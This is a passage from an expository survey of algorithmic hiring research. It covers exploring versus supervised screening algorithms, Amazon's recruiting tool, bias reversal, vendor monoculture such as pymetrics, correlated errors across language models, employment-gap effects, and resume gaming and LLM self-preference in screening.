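The supervised algorithm ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring algorithm, of a type called an upper confidence bound, added a bonus for being unlike the people in the training data:

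score = predicted chance + 1.96 × √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

Here x is the applicant's list of features, x̄ is the average list, and V measures how much each feature has varied in the training data, alone and together with the others. A feature adds a large bonus if it is far from the average and rare in the training data. If group membership were the only feature, an applicant from group B in the example above would get a bonus of 0.61, and one from group A would get 0.01. If the employer had already interviewed 100 people from B, the bonus for B would be 0.18. The formula covers all features at once, so an applicant can get a bonus for a degree in theatre as well as for an uncommon ethnicity.

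| | Recruiters | Supervised algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those picked | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those picked | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hiring yield (share of those picked whom the firm would hire) | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants in this period. Their share of the supervised algorithm's picks was about a third of that, and their share of the exploring algorithm's picks was nearly twice that. Nobody had instructed either algorithm to aim for diversity. The recruiters' yield comes from the records, but the algorithms' yields are estimates because the firm had never interviewed most of the people the algorithms picked.

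Li and colleagues also removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring algorithm's data. The Black and Hispanic share fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and the White share fell from 33% to 23%, while the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. The yield fell slightly. Most applicants were Asian, so the algorithm had treated being Asian as common and given Asian applicants lower bonuses. Once it had no data on ethnicity, their less usual education and work histories made them stand out.

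Another variant, a supervised algorithm with a quota, had to select each group in proportion to its share of applicants. Its yield was only about 10%. Li and colleagues attribute this to timing, because the quota required about one Black or Hispanic interviewee in every round, however strong that round's candidates were. This explanation seems incomplete. The firm interviewed between five and six people per 100 applicants, so even if it had rejected everyone interviewed under the quota, the yield would have dropped only from 32% to about 26%.

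### Estimating how the rejected would have done

The yields of 32% and 27% depend on what would have happened in interviews that never took place. Li and colleagues approached this problem in three ways.

The first comparison between the algorithms and the recruiters covered only applicants the firm had interviewed. It used another model, trained to predict whom the recruiters would pick. Among candidates on whom this recruiter model and the supervised algorithm disagreed, the firm had hired 5% to 8% of those the recruiter model preferred and 17% to 20% of those the algorithm preferred. Candidates with higher scores from the recruiter model were no more likely to be hired. But recruiters may have been most useful earlier, when they rejected hopeless candidates, and a comparison among interviewees can't show that.

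The second method covers all applicants by giving some results more weight. If recruiters interviewed one in twenty former depot managers, each of their interview results counts for twenty people. The yields in the table come from this method. It works only if the interviewed depot managers were no better than the others in ways the data omit. Li and colleagues think this is plausible because the recruiters saw little beyond the standardized file. The recruiters did see some extra details, however, such as which university an applicant had attended, while the model had only the university's rank.

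The third method tests that assumption. The firm assigned applications to recruiters at random, and a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. The firm hired strict recruiters' picks no more often than lenient recruiters' picks. If recruiters could spot quality that the data missed, it should have hired the strict recruiters' picks more often, because they passed only their favourites. Li and colleagues then looked at borderline applicants, whose chance of an interview depended on which recruiter they happened to get. Those with a high score from either algorithm were more likely to be hired. Applicants with high exploring scores were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic, while those with high supervised scores were less likely to be.

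Random assignment can't fill in the missing outcomes without further assumptions. Chen and colleagues prove that it can recover the true rate among all applicants if, roughly, the hidden information affects every decision-maker's choices in the same way. They consider this a strong condition that may often fail. Without it, one can calculate only upper and lower limits on the rate. For example, a strict recruiter might pass 4% of applicants and a lenient one 6%, with the firm hiring a tenth of each recruiter's picks. If the firm interviewed everybody, it might then hire anywhere from 0.6% to 94.6% of all applicants. Li and colleagues get narrower estimates by assuming that applicants with similar files are similar in other ways too. The test with strict and lenient recruiters supports this assumption but doesn't prove it.

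### What the simulation leaves open

The firm never used either algorithm. Li and colleagues ran them on old records, which had no interview result for many of the applicants the algorithms picked. In their example, an algorithm picks 50 theatre majors, of whom the firm had interviewed five. If those five were typical, the algorithm learns more slowly than it would in real use. If they were the best of the 50, it overestimates theatre majors and keeps picking too many of them.

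The algorithms also had little chance to improve in sixteen months of replayed data, and Li and colleagues saw no clear sign that either one did. The supervised algorithm's yield seemed to decline until it matched the exploring one's, but the estimates were too noisy to be sure. To test how the algorithms would learn, they altered the data so that Black applicants became steadily better during 2018, until the firm would hire every one it interviewed. The exploring algorithm soon picked mostly Black applicants. The supervised algorithm took much longer to do so, because it had been picking so few of them that it rarely received any evidence of the change. When Li and colleagues instead made a minority group's applicants worse, the exploring algorithm picked far fewer of them once results came in, whereas a quota would have kept the number up.

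The algorithms predicted hiring, not performance, and only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings. Among hires with ratings, those whom recruiters would have favoured did no better than others. Higher scores from the algorithms mostly went with better ratings, though some of these relationships were too weak to rule out chance. When Li and colleagues trained the algorithms to predict job offers instead of hires, the supervised and exploring versions differed more: the supervised version brought the Black and Hispanic share of selected applicants below 2%, while the exploring version raised it to about 15%.

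Exploration at the interview stage can't correct for biased interviewers. If interviewers mark down people from group B, more interviews will only produce a more precise estimate of how rarely those interviewers hire from B. To learn about the applicants' ability, an employer would have to explore by hiring people, which costs far more than an hour of interviewing.

### Who pays for exploration?

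By the estimated yields, exploring gave the employer five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the supervised algorithm. A firm with a fixed number of jobs would need extra interviews to fill them. The recruiters' 2,275 interviews from 2018 onwards led to about 228 hires. The same number of hires would take about 710 interviews at the supervised algorithm's yield of 32%, and about 840 at the exploring algorithm's 27%. The difference of 130 interviews is small next to the roughly 1,400 that either algorithm would have saved this firm, if the estimates are right. A firm whose recruiters choose well would save fewer interviews, so the extra ones needed for exploring might matter more to it.

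Whether exploration is worthwhile depends on how much hiring lies ahead. Li and colleagues describe the supervised approach as treating a prediction as a one-off problem, while exploration improves later choices. An employer that fills two jobs a year will rarely use what it learns. Exploration also helps little if past data already cover all kinds of applicants well and applicants' quality isn't changing.

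Some applicants also lose out. In the example, 25 people from group B get interviews they wouldn't otherwise have had. Five are hired, and the other 20 spend time preparing for an interview that the employer offered partly to collect data. Meanwhile, 25 people from group A lose their interviews, and seven or eight of them would have got a job. Someone from group A could fairly object that the employer passed them over for a candidate with a lower estimated chance of being hired. But under the other rule, the employer rejects everyone who later applies from group B because eight earlier applicants had bad interviews.

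A lottery is a simpler form of exploration. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) explains that learning from selective labels requires some randomness in decisions, so that everyone has some chance of a positive one. An employer might reserve one interview in twenty for an applicant drawn at random from those it rejected. It would then know exactly how likely each rejected applicant was to get an interview, which makes the weighting method much more reliable. A lottery would probably waste more interviews than an upper confidence bound does, because it includes kinds of applicants the employer already knows plenty about. But it would also catch errors about people with ordinary files and low scores, who get almost no bonus for being unusual.

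Employers seem to do little exploring on purpose. Li and colleagues found no report of a firm using an exploring algorithm to screen applicants, and as far as they could tell, most commercial products used supervised learning. They also warn that what benefits one firm may not benefit a whole market. The first employer to explore can find good people whom others overlook, but if all employers explored, they would compete for those people.

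### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's recruiting tool, the best-known failure of a learned hiring model, is often described as an example of a feedback loop. The main source is a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five people familiar with the project. According to the report, a team of about a dozen in Edinburgh began work in 2014 on software that would rate candidates from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them to recognize about 50,000 terms from resumes that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

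By 2015 Amazon had realized that its scores for technical jobs were not neutral between men and women. The models marked down resumes with the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' resumes, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to treat the terms it had found as neutral, but couldn't be sure it had found them all. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, seemingly almost at random. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

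Gebru (2019), in *Race and Gender*, cites the case as an example of "runaway feedback loops". She describes how a model trained at a company where women struggle to get hired or promoted learns to predict that women are unlikely to succeed. It then selects more men, who do well in a workplace that suits them, and their success becomes training data for the next model.

Dastin's report supports only the first step of Gebru's loop, in which models trained on an unbalanced past produced unbalanced scores. To complete the loop, Amazon would also have had to hire people because of those scores and then train the models on the people it hired. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon replied that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". Axios' *Amazon's AI recruiter favored men* (2018) presents this as a denial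 of what the sources had said, but Dastin notes that Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. His report does not mention the models being trained on their own picks. Even if they were, two or three years of picks would have added only modestly to ten years of resumes. The loop could happen at a company that kept such a tool for long enough, but nobody has shown that it happened at Amazon.

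### When a biased screener makes a group look better

The Amazon story fits a common saying about algorithms, "bias in, bias out". Labels are one way bias can get in. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) considers a resume scorer trained on the ratings of a biased manager, who marks some good candidates from a minority group as bad. Suppose that 80 out of 100 minority applicants with strong resumes are good, and that the manager marks down 31 of the 80. The records now show 49 good candidates and 51 bad ones. A model that has to give everyone with such a resume the same answer makes the fewest errors on these records by rejecting all 100, whereas it would have accepted all 100 if the manager had marked down only 29.

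But Rambachan and Roth (2019) prove in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that, under some conditions, the more biased a past decision-maker was against a group, the more a model trained on the resulting data favours that group. They call this bias reversal.

Suppose a manager is choosing among applicants from groups A and B who all have identical resumes. In each group, a third of the applicants have an 80% chance of succeeding in the job, a third have a 60% chance and a third have a 40% chance. The manager can tell which third someone belongs to, perhaps from a conversation, but doesn't record it. He hires everyone from group A with at least a 60% chance. He dislikes group B and hires only those with an 80% chance. The people he hires from B are therefore more likely to succeed, on average, than the people he hires from A. What a model learns from his hiring data depends on which outcome it predicts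 and for whom.

| What the model predicts | Whose records it uses | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the job | People the manager hired | 70% | 80% |
| Being hired | All applicants | 67% | 33% |
| Being hired and succeeding | All applicants | 47% | 27% |

The true success rate is 60% in both groups. A model of job success overestimates the rate for both, and does so more for B because the manager was stricter with B's applicants. The other two models reproduce his bias, and the last one effectively treats everyone he rejected as someone who would have failed.

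Reversal needs several conditions to hold together:

- The employer has outcomes only for people it selected, and trains the model on those people alone.
- The biased manager sets a higher bar for one group but otherwise judges candidates correctly, or at least without errors that favour either group. Rambachan and Roth don't cover managers who act on stereotypes or who judge one group less accurately than another.
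- The manager uses relevant information that the data lack.
- The outcome itself is free of bias.

The last condition often fails. Employers usually measure job performance by a manager's review, and Fawkes and colleagues cite extensive evidence that such reviews are often discriminatory. The first condition fails wherever a vendor trains a model to recognize people who already work at a company, as pymetrics did. The third probably failed at the firm that Li and colleagues studied, since its strict recruiters picked no better than its lenient ones. Li and colleagues followed Rambachan and Roth by training only on interviewed applicants, to avoid treating a recruiter's rejection as proof of low quality. Black and Hispanic applicants still made up a low share of the supervised algorithm's picks, so this precaution doesn't guarantee a reversal.

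If the model doesn't receive the applicants' group as a feature, the effect can be in either direction, depending on how well other features reveal the group. Rambachan and Roth illustrate their theorems with records of police searches in New York, removing some searches to imitate different degrees of bias. The results matched their predictions, but Rambachan and Roth report no comparable test with hiring data.

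Retraining would also gradually correct a reversal. Suppose the model replaces the manager in the example and hires from group B, whose success rate it estimates at 80%. It has no data on what the manager noticed in conversation, so it hires from all three thirds, and 60% of those hired succeed. After retraining on these results, it lowers its estimate for B to 60% and starts hiring from group A, which it still estimates at 70%. Only 60% of those hires succeed too, so the next retraining lowers the estimate for A to 60%. After these two rounds, both estimates are right. The errors disappear because overestimating a group leads the model to hire from it, which produces new data. A model that had inherited the manager's bias would hire few people from B and get much less evidence against its estimate.

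### No record of who was passed over

The firms in these examples at least have the files of the people they rejected. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited a hiring system that kept less. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches registered job seekers with employers. One of its analysts turns an employer's vacancy into filters and keywords, searches the commercial platform TalentClue, and shortlists candidates from the results. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022.

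Nobody recorded which candidates a search had left out, or which keywords and filters the analyst had used. Analysts gave no reasons for their choices from the remaining profiles. After the agency sent an employer a shortlist, it did not systematically collect the employer's decisions. TalentClue's vendor kept the platform's matching and ranking method secret from the agency and the auditors, so it isn't clear whether the platform learned from past data.

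The three methods that Li and colleagues used would be of little use with such records. Weighting requires knowing who could have been chosen and wasn't, and comparing strict and lenient recruiters requires knowing how each treated similar candidates. If an analyst's favourite keyword excluded good candidates, neither the analyst nor the agency could have noticed.

People aged 55 and over were so scarce in the agency's data that comparison with outside statistics revealed the gap. They made up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but practically none appeared in the data at any stage. Galdón-Clavell offers three possible explanations. Older people may not have registered, searches or employers' requirements may have excluded them (age was one of the filters analysts could set), or someone may have removed them from the dataset before the auditors received it. The records don't show which of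 these happened.

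## What happens when many employers use the same screening software?

An employer that wrongly rejects someone may never find out, but the applicant can still try elsewhere. This helps only if the next employer judges differently. Many large employers buy screening from the same few vendors. More than 60% of the Fortune 100 used the hiring software company HireVue by May 2023, according to a figure cited by Bommasani and colleagues. When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. The main worry is systemic rejection, in which every employer a person applies to rejects them.

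*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) recounts the case of Kyle Behm, whose job applications repeatedly failed. He eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had seemingly picked up on his mental health condition and marked him down for it. The US lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* is based on a similar complaint about one vendor's software.

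### Ten applications through one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues could use the pymetrics records to follow the same person across employers. The 4.2 million applications came from about 3.4 million people and went to 156 employers in industries from finance to warehousing. Because pymetrics trained its models on each client's own employees, two employers would normally have different models.

Those models still had a lot in common. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and every model compared a client's employees with profiles from the same pymetrics database. Pymetrics reused game results for 330 days, so someone who played badly once had the same results with every client they applied to during that time. Also, 42 models served positions at more than one company, so an applicant who failed one of these models at one company automatically failed it at the others. But few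 people applied to two companies with the same model, so shared models explain little of the overall pattern.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got "do not recommend" from all four. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got it from all ten. A naive calculation takes the average rejection rate of 41.8% and treats every decision as independent:

| Positions applied to | Expected share rejected by all | Observed share |
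|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.418⁴ = 3.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.418¹⁰ = 0.02% | 4% |

For ten applications, the observed share is almost 250 times the expected one, but it is based on few people. About 84% of applicants applied only once and just 522 applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 21 people, compared with probably none under the naive calculation.

Part of the gap comes from differences between positions. Suppose half of all applicants apply only to positions that reject 20% of people, and the other half only to positions that reject 64%. The average rejection rate is still 42%, but even if every decision is independent, 0.6% of those who apply to ten positions will be rejected from all ten, about 35 times the naive figure.

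Bommasani and colleagues account for this in their baseline. For each applicant, they multiply the actual rejection rates of the positions that person applied to, then average the results across applicants. This gives the rate at which ten different people, one sent to each position, would all be rejected. The observed rate was significantly above this baseline for every number of applications.

The baseline doesn't account for differences between applicants. Suppose 12% of applicants have a 90% chance of rejection at any position, and everyone else has a 35% chance. The average rejection rate is again about 42%, and about 4% of people would be rejected from all ten positions, as in the data. Those 4% might be people whom the software misjudges in the same way each time, or people who would do badly in all ten jobs. The study has no independent measure of applicants' quality that could distinguish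 these explanations. People who keep getting rejected also have more reason to keep applying, which could raise the share of people with ten applications who were rejected every time.

To find out what happens without a common vendor, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters. The experiment had sent about 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants who heard back from nobody closely matched the baseline. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra repeated rejections may be specific to centralized assessment.

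This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and his co-authors designed the resumes to be about equally appealing, which gave employers little reason to agree on which applicants were worst. Real applicants differ much more, so separate recruiters might well agree about many of them. The reanalysis also had to count similar resumes as one applicant, because the experiment rarely sent an identical resume to several companies.

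### What if everyone applied everywhere?

A pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same game results, so it can score people for jobs they never applied to. Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to run 495 models on a random sample of 1,000 applicants, and got usable results for 939. None of the 939 failed every model. The least successful applicant passed 52 models, or 11%. If that person applied for jobs that used ten of the 495 models, chosen at random, they would have about a one in three chance of failing all ten.

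Nobody applies to every job, so the researchers also ran a more realistic version. They linked two models if at least one real applicant had applied through both, and let each person in the sample apply only through models linked to those they had actually used. Each person could apply through 145 models on average. When the researchers drew models at random from each person's set, it took 25 applications for the systemic rejection rate to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

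The researchers chose the number of applications, so differences in persistence can't explain this result, though differences in ability still could. A recommendation only puts an application in front of a recruiter, so getting an interview would take more applications than getting a recommendation.

### Racial gaps that cancel out

The overall impact ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants pools all of pymetrics' positions. Earlier research from pymetrics had reported only such pooled figures, which can hide large differences between positions. If 70% of White and 40% of Black applicants are selected for one position, and the reverse is true for another with as many applicants from each group, the pooled rates are equal.

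Of the 772 positions with enough data, 82 showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Those 82 positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. For Asian applicants, 5% of positions showed adverse impact, and those positions received 15% of all applications from Asian applicants. If the software had recommended each group at the rate of the position's most selected group, it would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

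These gaps arose even though the games contain no obvious demographic information and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. Bommasani and colleagues expect their count is too low, because about 60% of applicants gave no race. They can't say whether another method would have produced smaller gaps while serving the employers equally well.

### A better algorithm and worse hires

Monoculture could also harm employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank candidates with its own recruiters or with software that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

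Suppose two firms each hire one person from the same three candidates, one good and two weak. A firm's own recruiters rank the good candidate first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The software does slightly better, ranking her first 53% of the time, second 28% and last 19%. If both firms use the software, they share one ranking, so one of them hires her whenever she is in the top two, which is 81% of the time.

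If each firm uses its own recruiters, the first firm hires her 50% of the time. Otherwise it hires a weak candidate, and the second firm then has a 65% chance of ranking her above the remaining weak one. Her total chance of a job is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.65 = 82.5%. The less accurate method does better because the second firm judges her independently and can hire her even if the first firm wrongly passed her over.

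Each firm nevertheless does better for itself by choosing the software. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring the good candidate.

| | Rival uses software | Rival uses own recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses software | 40.5% | 43.3% |
| Firm uses own recruiters | 40.3% | 41.3% |

Each firm has a better chance with the software, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it, and each ends up with a 40.5% chance instead of the 41.3% it would have had if neither had used it. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, however good the firms' own recruiters are, some shared algorithm has this effect.

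The loss is small here, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm removes it. If the software ranked the good candidate first 60% of the time and second 25% of the time, she would get a job 85% of the time, more often than with separate recruiters. A shared model can therefore do better than several poor ones, but being slightly more accurate than each of them isn't enough.

With many firms, the advantage of variety can be much larger. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, shows that firms using separate methods can make better hires than firms sharing one algorithm, even if each separate method is much noisier. As Hedden and Raghavan explain, a candidate in this model needs a high enough score from only one firm, and with many firms a better candidate's highest score is very likely to beat a worse candidate's. This depends on extreme errors being rare. If they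 are common, a weak candidate can get a job through one score that is far too high, and with enough firms hiring becomes no better than choosing at random.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, put a limit on how much value is lost when firms choose their own methods. If no firm would gain by switching methods, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best combination of available methods would achieve.

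The proof starts with the candidates each firm would hire under the best combination of methods. If other firms have already hired candidates worth at least half the total, that value isn't lost. Otherwise, candidates worth more than half are still available when each firm's turn comes. Firms could get at least that much by switching methods, so if none wants to switch, they must already be doing as well.

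The guarantee requires each method to be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than to reverse them. Software that consistently underrates one kind of applicant can break this condition, which weakens or removes the guarantee. Even when the guarantee holds, losing nearly half the value would be serious.

Firms could also combine their methods. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Hedden and Raghavan gave every firm the average of all the firms' estimates. This produced better hires than letting each firm use its own estimate, and both did better than a single ordinary algorithm. But somebody would have to pay for the separate assessments and persuade competitors to share them, and Hedden and Raghavan aren't sure this is feasible. They consider the lack of exploration perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture.

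### Do different language models make different mistakes?

The argument for using different screening methods depends on those methods making different errors. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that systems that share components, such as training data, will fail the same people more often. Employers that screen with language models from different companies might therefore get less variety than they expect.

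*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions and 42% on another. Random guessing would give 33% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

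The researchers then had 20 models rate how well 60 resumes fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the pairs by hand. They counted any difference between a model's rating and the human rating as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these errors was about 0.65, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This figure probably overstates how often the models share a mistake. If the human rater misjudged a resume, every model that judged it correctly would appear to make the same error.

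Kim and colleagues also simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used one model, they would have picked the same quarter, and 75% would have got none. Using a mix of models excluded far fewer applicants than a single model would, but far more than independent judgements would. Some of the excluded 20% may have been unsuitable for the job.

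In a second simulation, each of 30 firms had one job to fill. Among the markets with language models, firms made the best hires when each used one of the latest models, even though these models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models. Firms did worst when they all used the same model. However, the researchers picked that model at random and it was often weak, so the result doesn't show what would happen if every firm used the best model. The newest models tested date from 2024, and today's models may agree with each other more or less than those did.

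Applicants who found a job did best when all firms used the same model, because a high-ranked applicant got many offers and could choose among them. Sending 30 applications instead of one only doubled an applicant's chance of a job when firms shared a model, but multiplied it by seven when firms ranked people at random. This matches a prediction in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*. People with the time to apply widely have more of an advantage when firms' rankings differ.

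### The same number of jobs

In the first simulation, each firm always interviews the same number of people, so more applicants get no interviews when the firms' models agree. In the second, every job gets filled, so the number of people without a job is always the same.

Critics including Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the pymetrics study, and Deborah Hellman argue that people shut out by a shared algorithm lose access to opportunities across a whole sector. They have proposed making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate hiring. Hedden and Raghavan's main reply is that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one whatever software the firms use. Using different algorithms doesn't protect every good candidate either, because someone whom every algorithm ranks second can miss out if each firm has a different favourite.

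However, jobs don't always get filled. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) models firms that all interview the top scorers on a shared algorithm. The firms compete for the same few people, so some interviews are wasted. In the model, outcomes can improve greatly if firms consider their rivals' choices instead of just following the ranking.

It also matters whether the same people miss out every year. Hedden and Raghavan find no clear reason why a single algorithm would make this more likely, since any decent algorithm will respond to things that change, such as recent job performance and new credentials. But being out of work also changes a person's record. Someone without a job has no recent performance to show, and the gap on their resume grows every month.

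### How a rejection ends up on a resume

The former depot manager had an eight-month gap because she was caring for a parent. If screening software rejects her for another six months, her gap will be 14 months. Many employers filter out applicants with gaps longer than six months, and the next employer will see the gap but not the reasons for it. So a rejection that left almost nothing in the first employer's records can become a feature in another employer's data.

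pymetrics' own scores wouldn't fall as a result, because they depended on games and not on resumes. An applicant whom pymetrics kept rejecting could be harmed this way only at employers that looked at work history.

Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013), in *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, tested how employers respond to gaps in employment. In 2011 and 2012 they sent about 12,000 invented resumes to about 3,000 openings in sales, customer service and office work across the 100 largest US metropolitan areas. A quarter of the applicants had a job. The rest had been out of work for 1 to 36 months, chosen at random, so gaps were unrelated to anything else on the resume.

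The share of applicants who got an interview request fell from about 7% after one month out of work to about 4% after eight months, a drop of about 45%. Further months made almost no difference. For someone who sends ten applications, this drop would cut the chance of at least one request from 52% to 34%, if employers decide independently. Extra months out of work would therefore do the most harm to someone who has just lost a job. The depot manager has already been out of work long enough that more months would make little difference, unless she meets a filter with a later cutoff.

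Employment gaps hurt applicants more in cities where jobs were plentiful. Kroft and colleagues take this as a sign that employers treat a gap as evidence of how earlier employers judged the applicant. A long search suggests that several firms have considered and rejected the person when jobs are plentiful, but it may only mean bad luck when jobs are scarce.

This way of reading a gap goes wrong when earlier employers used the same software. Suppose half of all candidates are strong, and a screening model rejects 40% of the strong ones and 60% of the weak ones. After five independent rejections, the chance that a candidate is strong is 12%. If all five employers used the same model, the last four rejections add no information, and the chance stays at 40%. An employer that sees only a long gap can't tell these cases apart, so it may count one model's mistake five times.

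In a later experiment, *Audit Study of Application Callbacks*, Farber, Silverman and von Wachter (2016) sent out applications for office jobs from experienced, college-educated women. They found no relationship between how long the applicants had been out of work and whether employers asked them for an interview. They note that Kroft and colleagues found their effect among younger workers, while older people tend to stay unemployed for longer. The effect may therefore depend on the applicant's age or the kind of job.

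Real job seekers also differ in ways that invented ones don't. People who are easy to employ find work first, so those still looking after a year would have had lower chances from the start. *Duration Dependence in Finding a Job* uses a model of employers and job seekers to separate this from the effect of being out of work longer. It attributes 55% of the fall in people's chances of finding a job to the longer time out of work and 45% to the change in who is still looking. Employers don't account for all of the 55%, because job seekers in the model also learn from their results and adjust their search.

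Nobody appears to have measured the whole chain, from a rejection by software to a longer gap in employment and then to a lower score from another employer's software. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the first rejection could lengthen unemployment and thereby reduce later interviews, but their data cover only the software's recommendations. Kroft and colleagues measured how employers responded to made-up employment gaps, but couldn't tell whether a person or a program had made each decision.

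Researchers could test the first step by comparing how long applicants just below and just above the pymetrics cutoff stayed out of work. To test the remaining steps, they would need the same people's employment histories and the scores other vendors later gave them, which the pymetrics records don't contain.

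## How do job seekers change when software reads their applications?

The former depot manager can't undo the gap on her resume, but she might describe her dealings with suppliers as "sales negotiations" because she has heard that screening software looks for the word "sales". Or she might take a course and learn to sell. Both would be strategic responses, which are changes people make because of how they expect a model to score them. A strategic response is called gaming if it changes only the resume, and improvement if the worker gains the skill.

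If many applicants add the word "sales" to their resumes without learning to sell, the word becomes a worse predictor of who can sell. But rewording a resume to suit the software can also make it more accurate, since a depot manager may have done much the same work as a salesperson under a different job title. Rewording does more harm when some applicants can do it more easily than others.

### When is it worth changing a resume?

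Moritz Hardt and colleagues published the standard model of gaming in 2015, and Somerstep, Sun and Ritov (2024), in *Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets*, restate it. A person with features x, facing a scoring rule f, submits the features x′ that maximize

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where c is the cost of getting from x to x′. People therefore change a feature when the gain in score is worth more to them than the change costs. The key assumption is that they know the rule and can change their features without changing the outcome that the employer cares about.

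Suppose an employer wants to interview everyone whose true score is at least 60 out of 100, and an interview is worth $200 to each applicant. Some applicants can add a point to their score for $10, perhaps because they have a good writing tool. For others, a point costs $40. Applicants will spend up to $200 on the points they need, so the first group can add up to 20 points and the second up to 5.

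| Employer's cutoff | Lowest true score that gets an interview, at $10 a point | Lowest true score that gets an interview, at $40 a point |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 55 |
| 65 | 45 | 60 |
| 80 | 60 | 75 |

A cutoff of 80 keeps out unqualified applicants with low costs. It also shuts out applicants with high costs and true scores between 60 and 75, even though they are as able as some low-cost applicants who get in. Moving the cutoff doesn't help, because the gap between the two groups is always 15 points. If everyone paid $10 to raise their score by a point, a cutoff of 80 would select exactly the right people, but an applicant with a true score of 60 would have to spend as much as the interview is worth to get one.

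Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, model an employer who sees each applicant's record, such as credentials and work history, and can also ask for a report, such as a cover letter or a take-home task, which applicants can inflate. As these differences in cost grow, the hiring rule that is best for employer and applicants together approaches one that ignores the reports and chooses on the record alone. The proof covers every possible rule, including ones that hire some people by lottery.

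The result assumes that, among applicants with the same record, the ability to inflate a report is unrelated to hidden quality. Qian and Yu give the example of surgeons, whose skill at polishing a resume with AI need not reflect their skill at surgery. They also cite evidence that AI helps weaker writers most, which could make the assumption false.

Choosing on the record alone would be bad for the depot manager, because her record counts against her. To give such people a second route, Qian and Yu propose that the employer admit applicants with strong records directly and let some of the others qualify through a demanding report. An employer that ignores the burden on applicants has less reason to stop asking everyone for reports. In one of their examples, the employer hires the same people with or without reports, while applicants spend nearly the full value of the job producing them.

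### Does a language model favour its own writing?

Applicants can now easily rewrite a resume with a chatbot, but they don't all use the same chatbot. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether a language model that screens resumes favours text it wrote. The study used 2,245 resumes that people had written before chatbots were common. Nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3-70B, each wrote a new opening summary for every resume, based on the rest of the document and within a set range of lengths. Each model then compared its own summary with the original, shown in random order, and picked the one it rated stronger.

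Eight of the nine models picked their own summary more often than the human-written one. After Xu and colleagues adjusted for measurable features of the writing, such as length and tone, five large models still showed a bias of 67% to 82%. GPT-4o's 82% means that it would pick its own summary about 91% of the time and an equally well-written human one 9% of the time, a difference of 82 percentage points. Human raters also compared some of the pairs, and the three models tested on these tended to choose their own summary even when the raters preferred the human-written one.

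The results were much weaker when both summaries came from language models. After the adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 still favoured its own writing, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. None of the three models had a statistically significant bias towards its own summaries when measured against the human raters' choices.

Xu and colleagues also report that applicants who write their resumes with the same model that screens them are 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who write their own. The range covers 24 occupations, and the gap is largest in fields such as sales and accounting. These figures come from simulated hiring, in which a model chose four finalists from ten resumes, made up of a human-written and a model-written version for each of five people. Taken as ratios, they mean that the model's own versions won between 2.2 and 2.5 of the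 four places on average, where an even split would give them two. Real applicants don't compete against copies of themselves, and differences in their qualifications would make writing style matter less.

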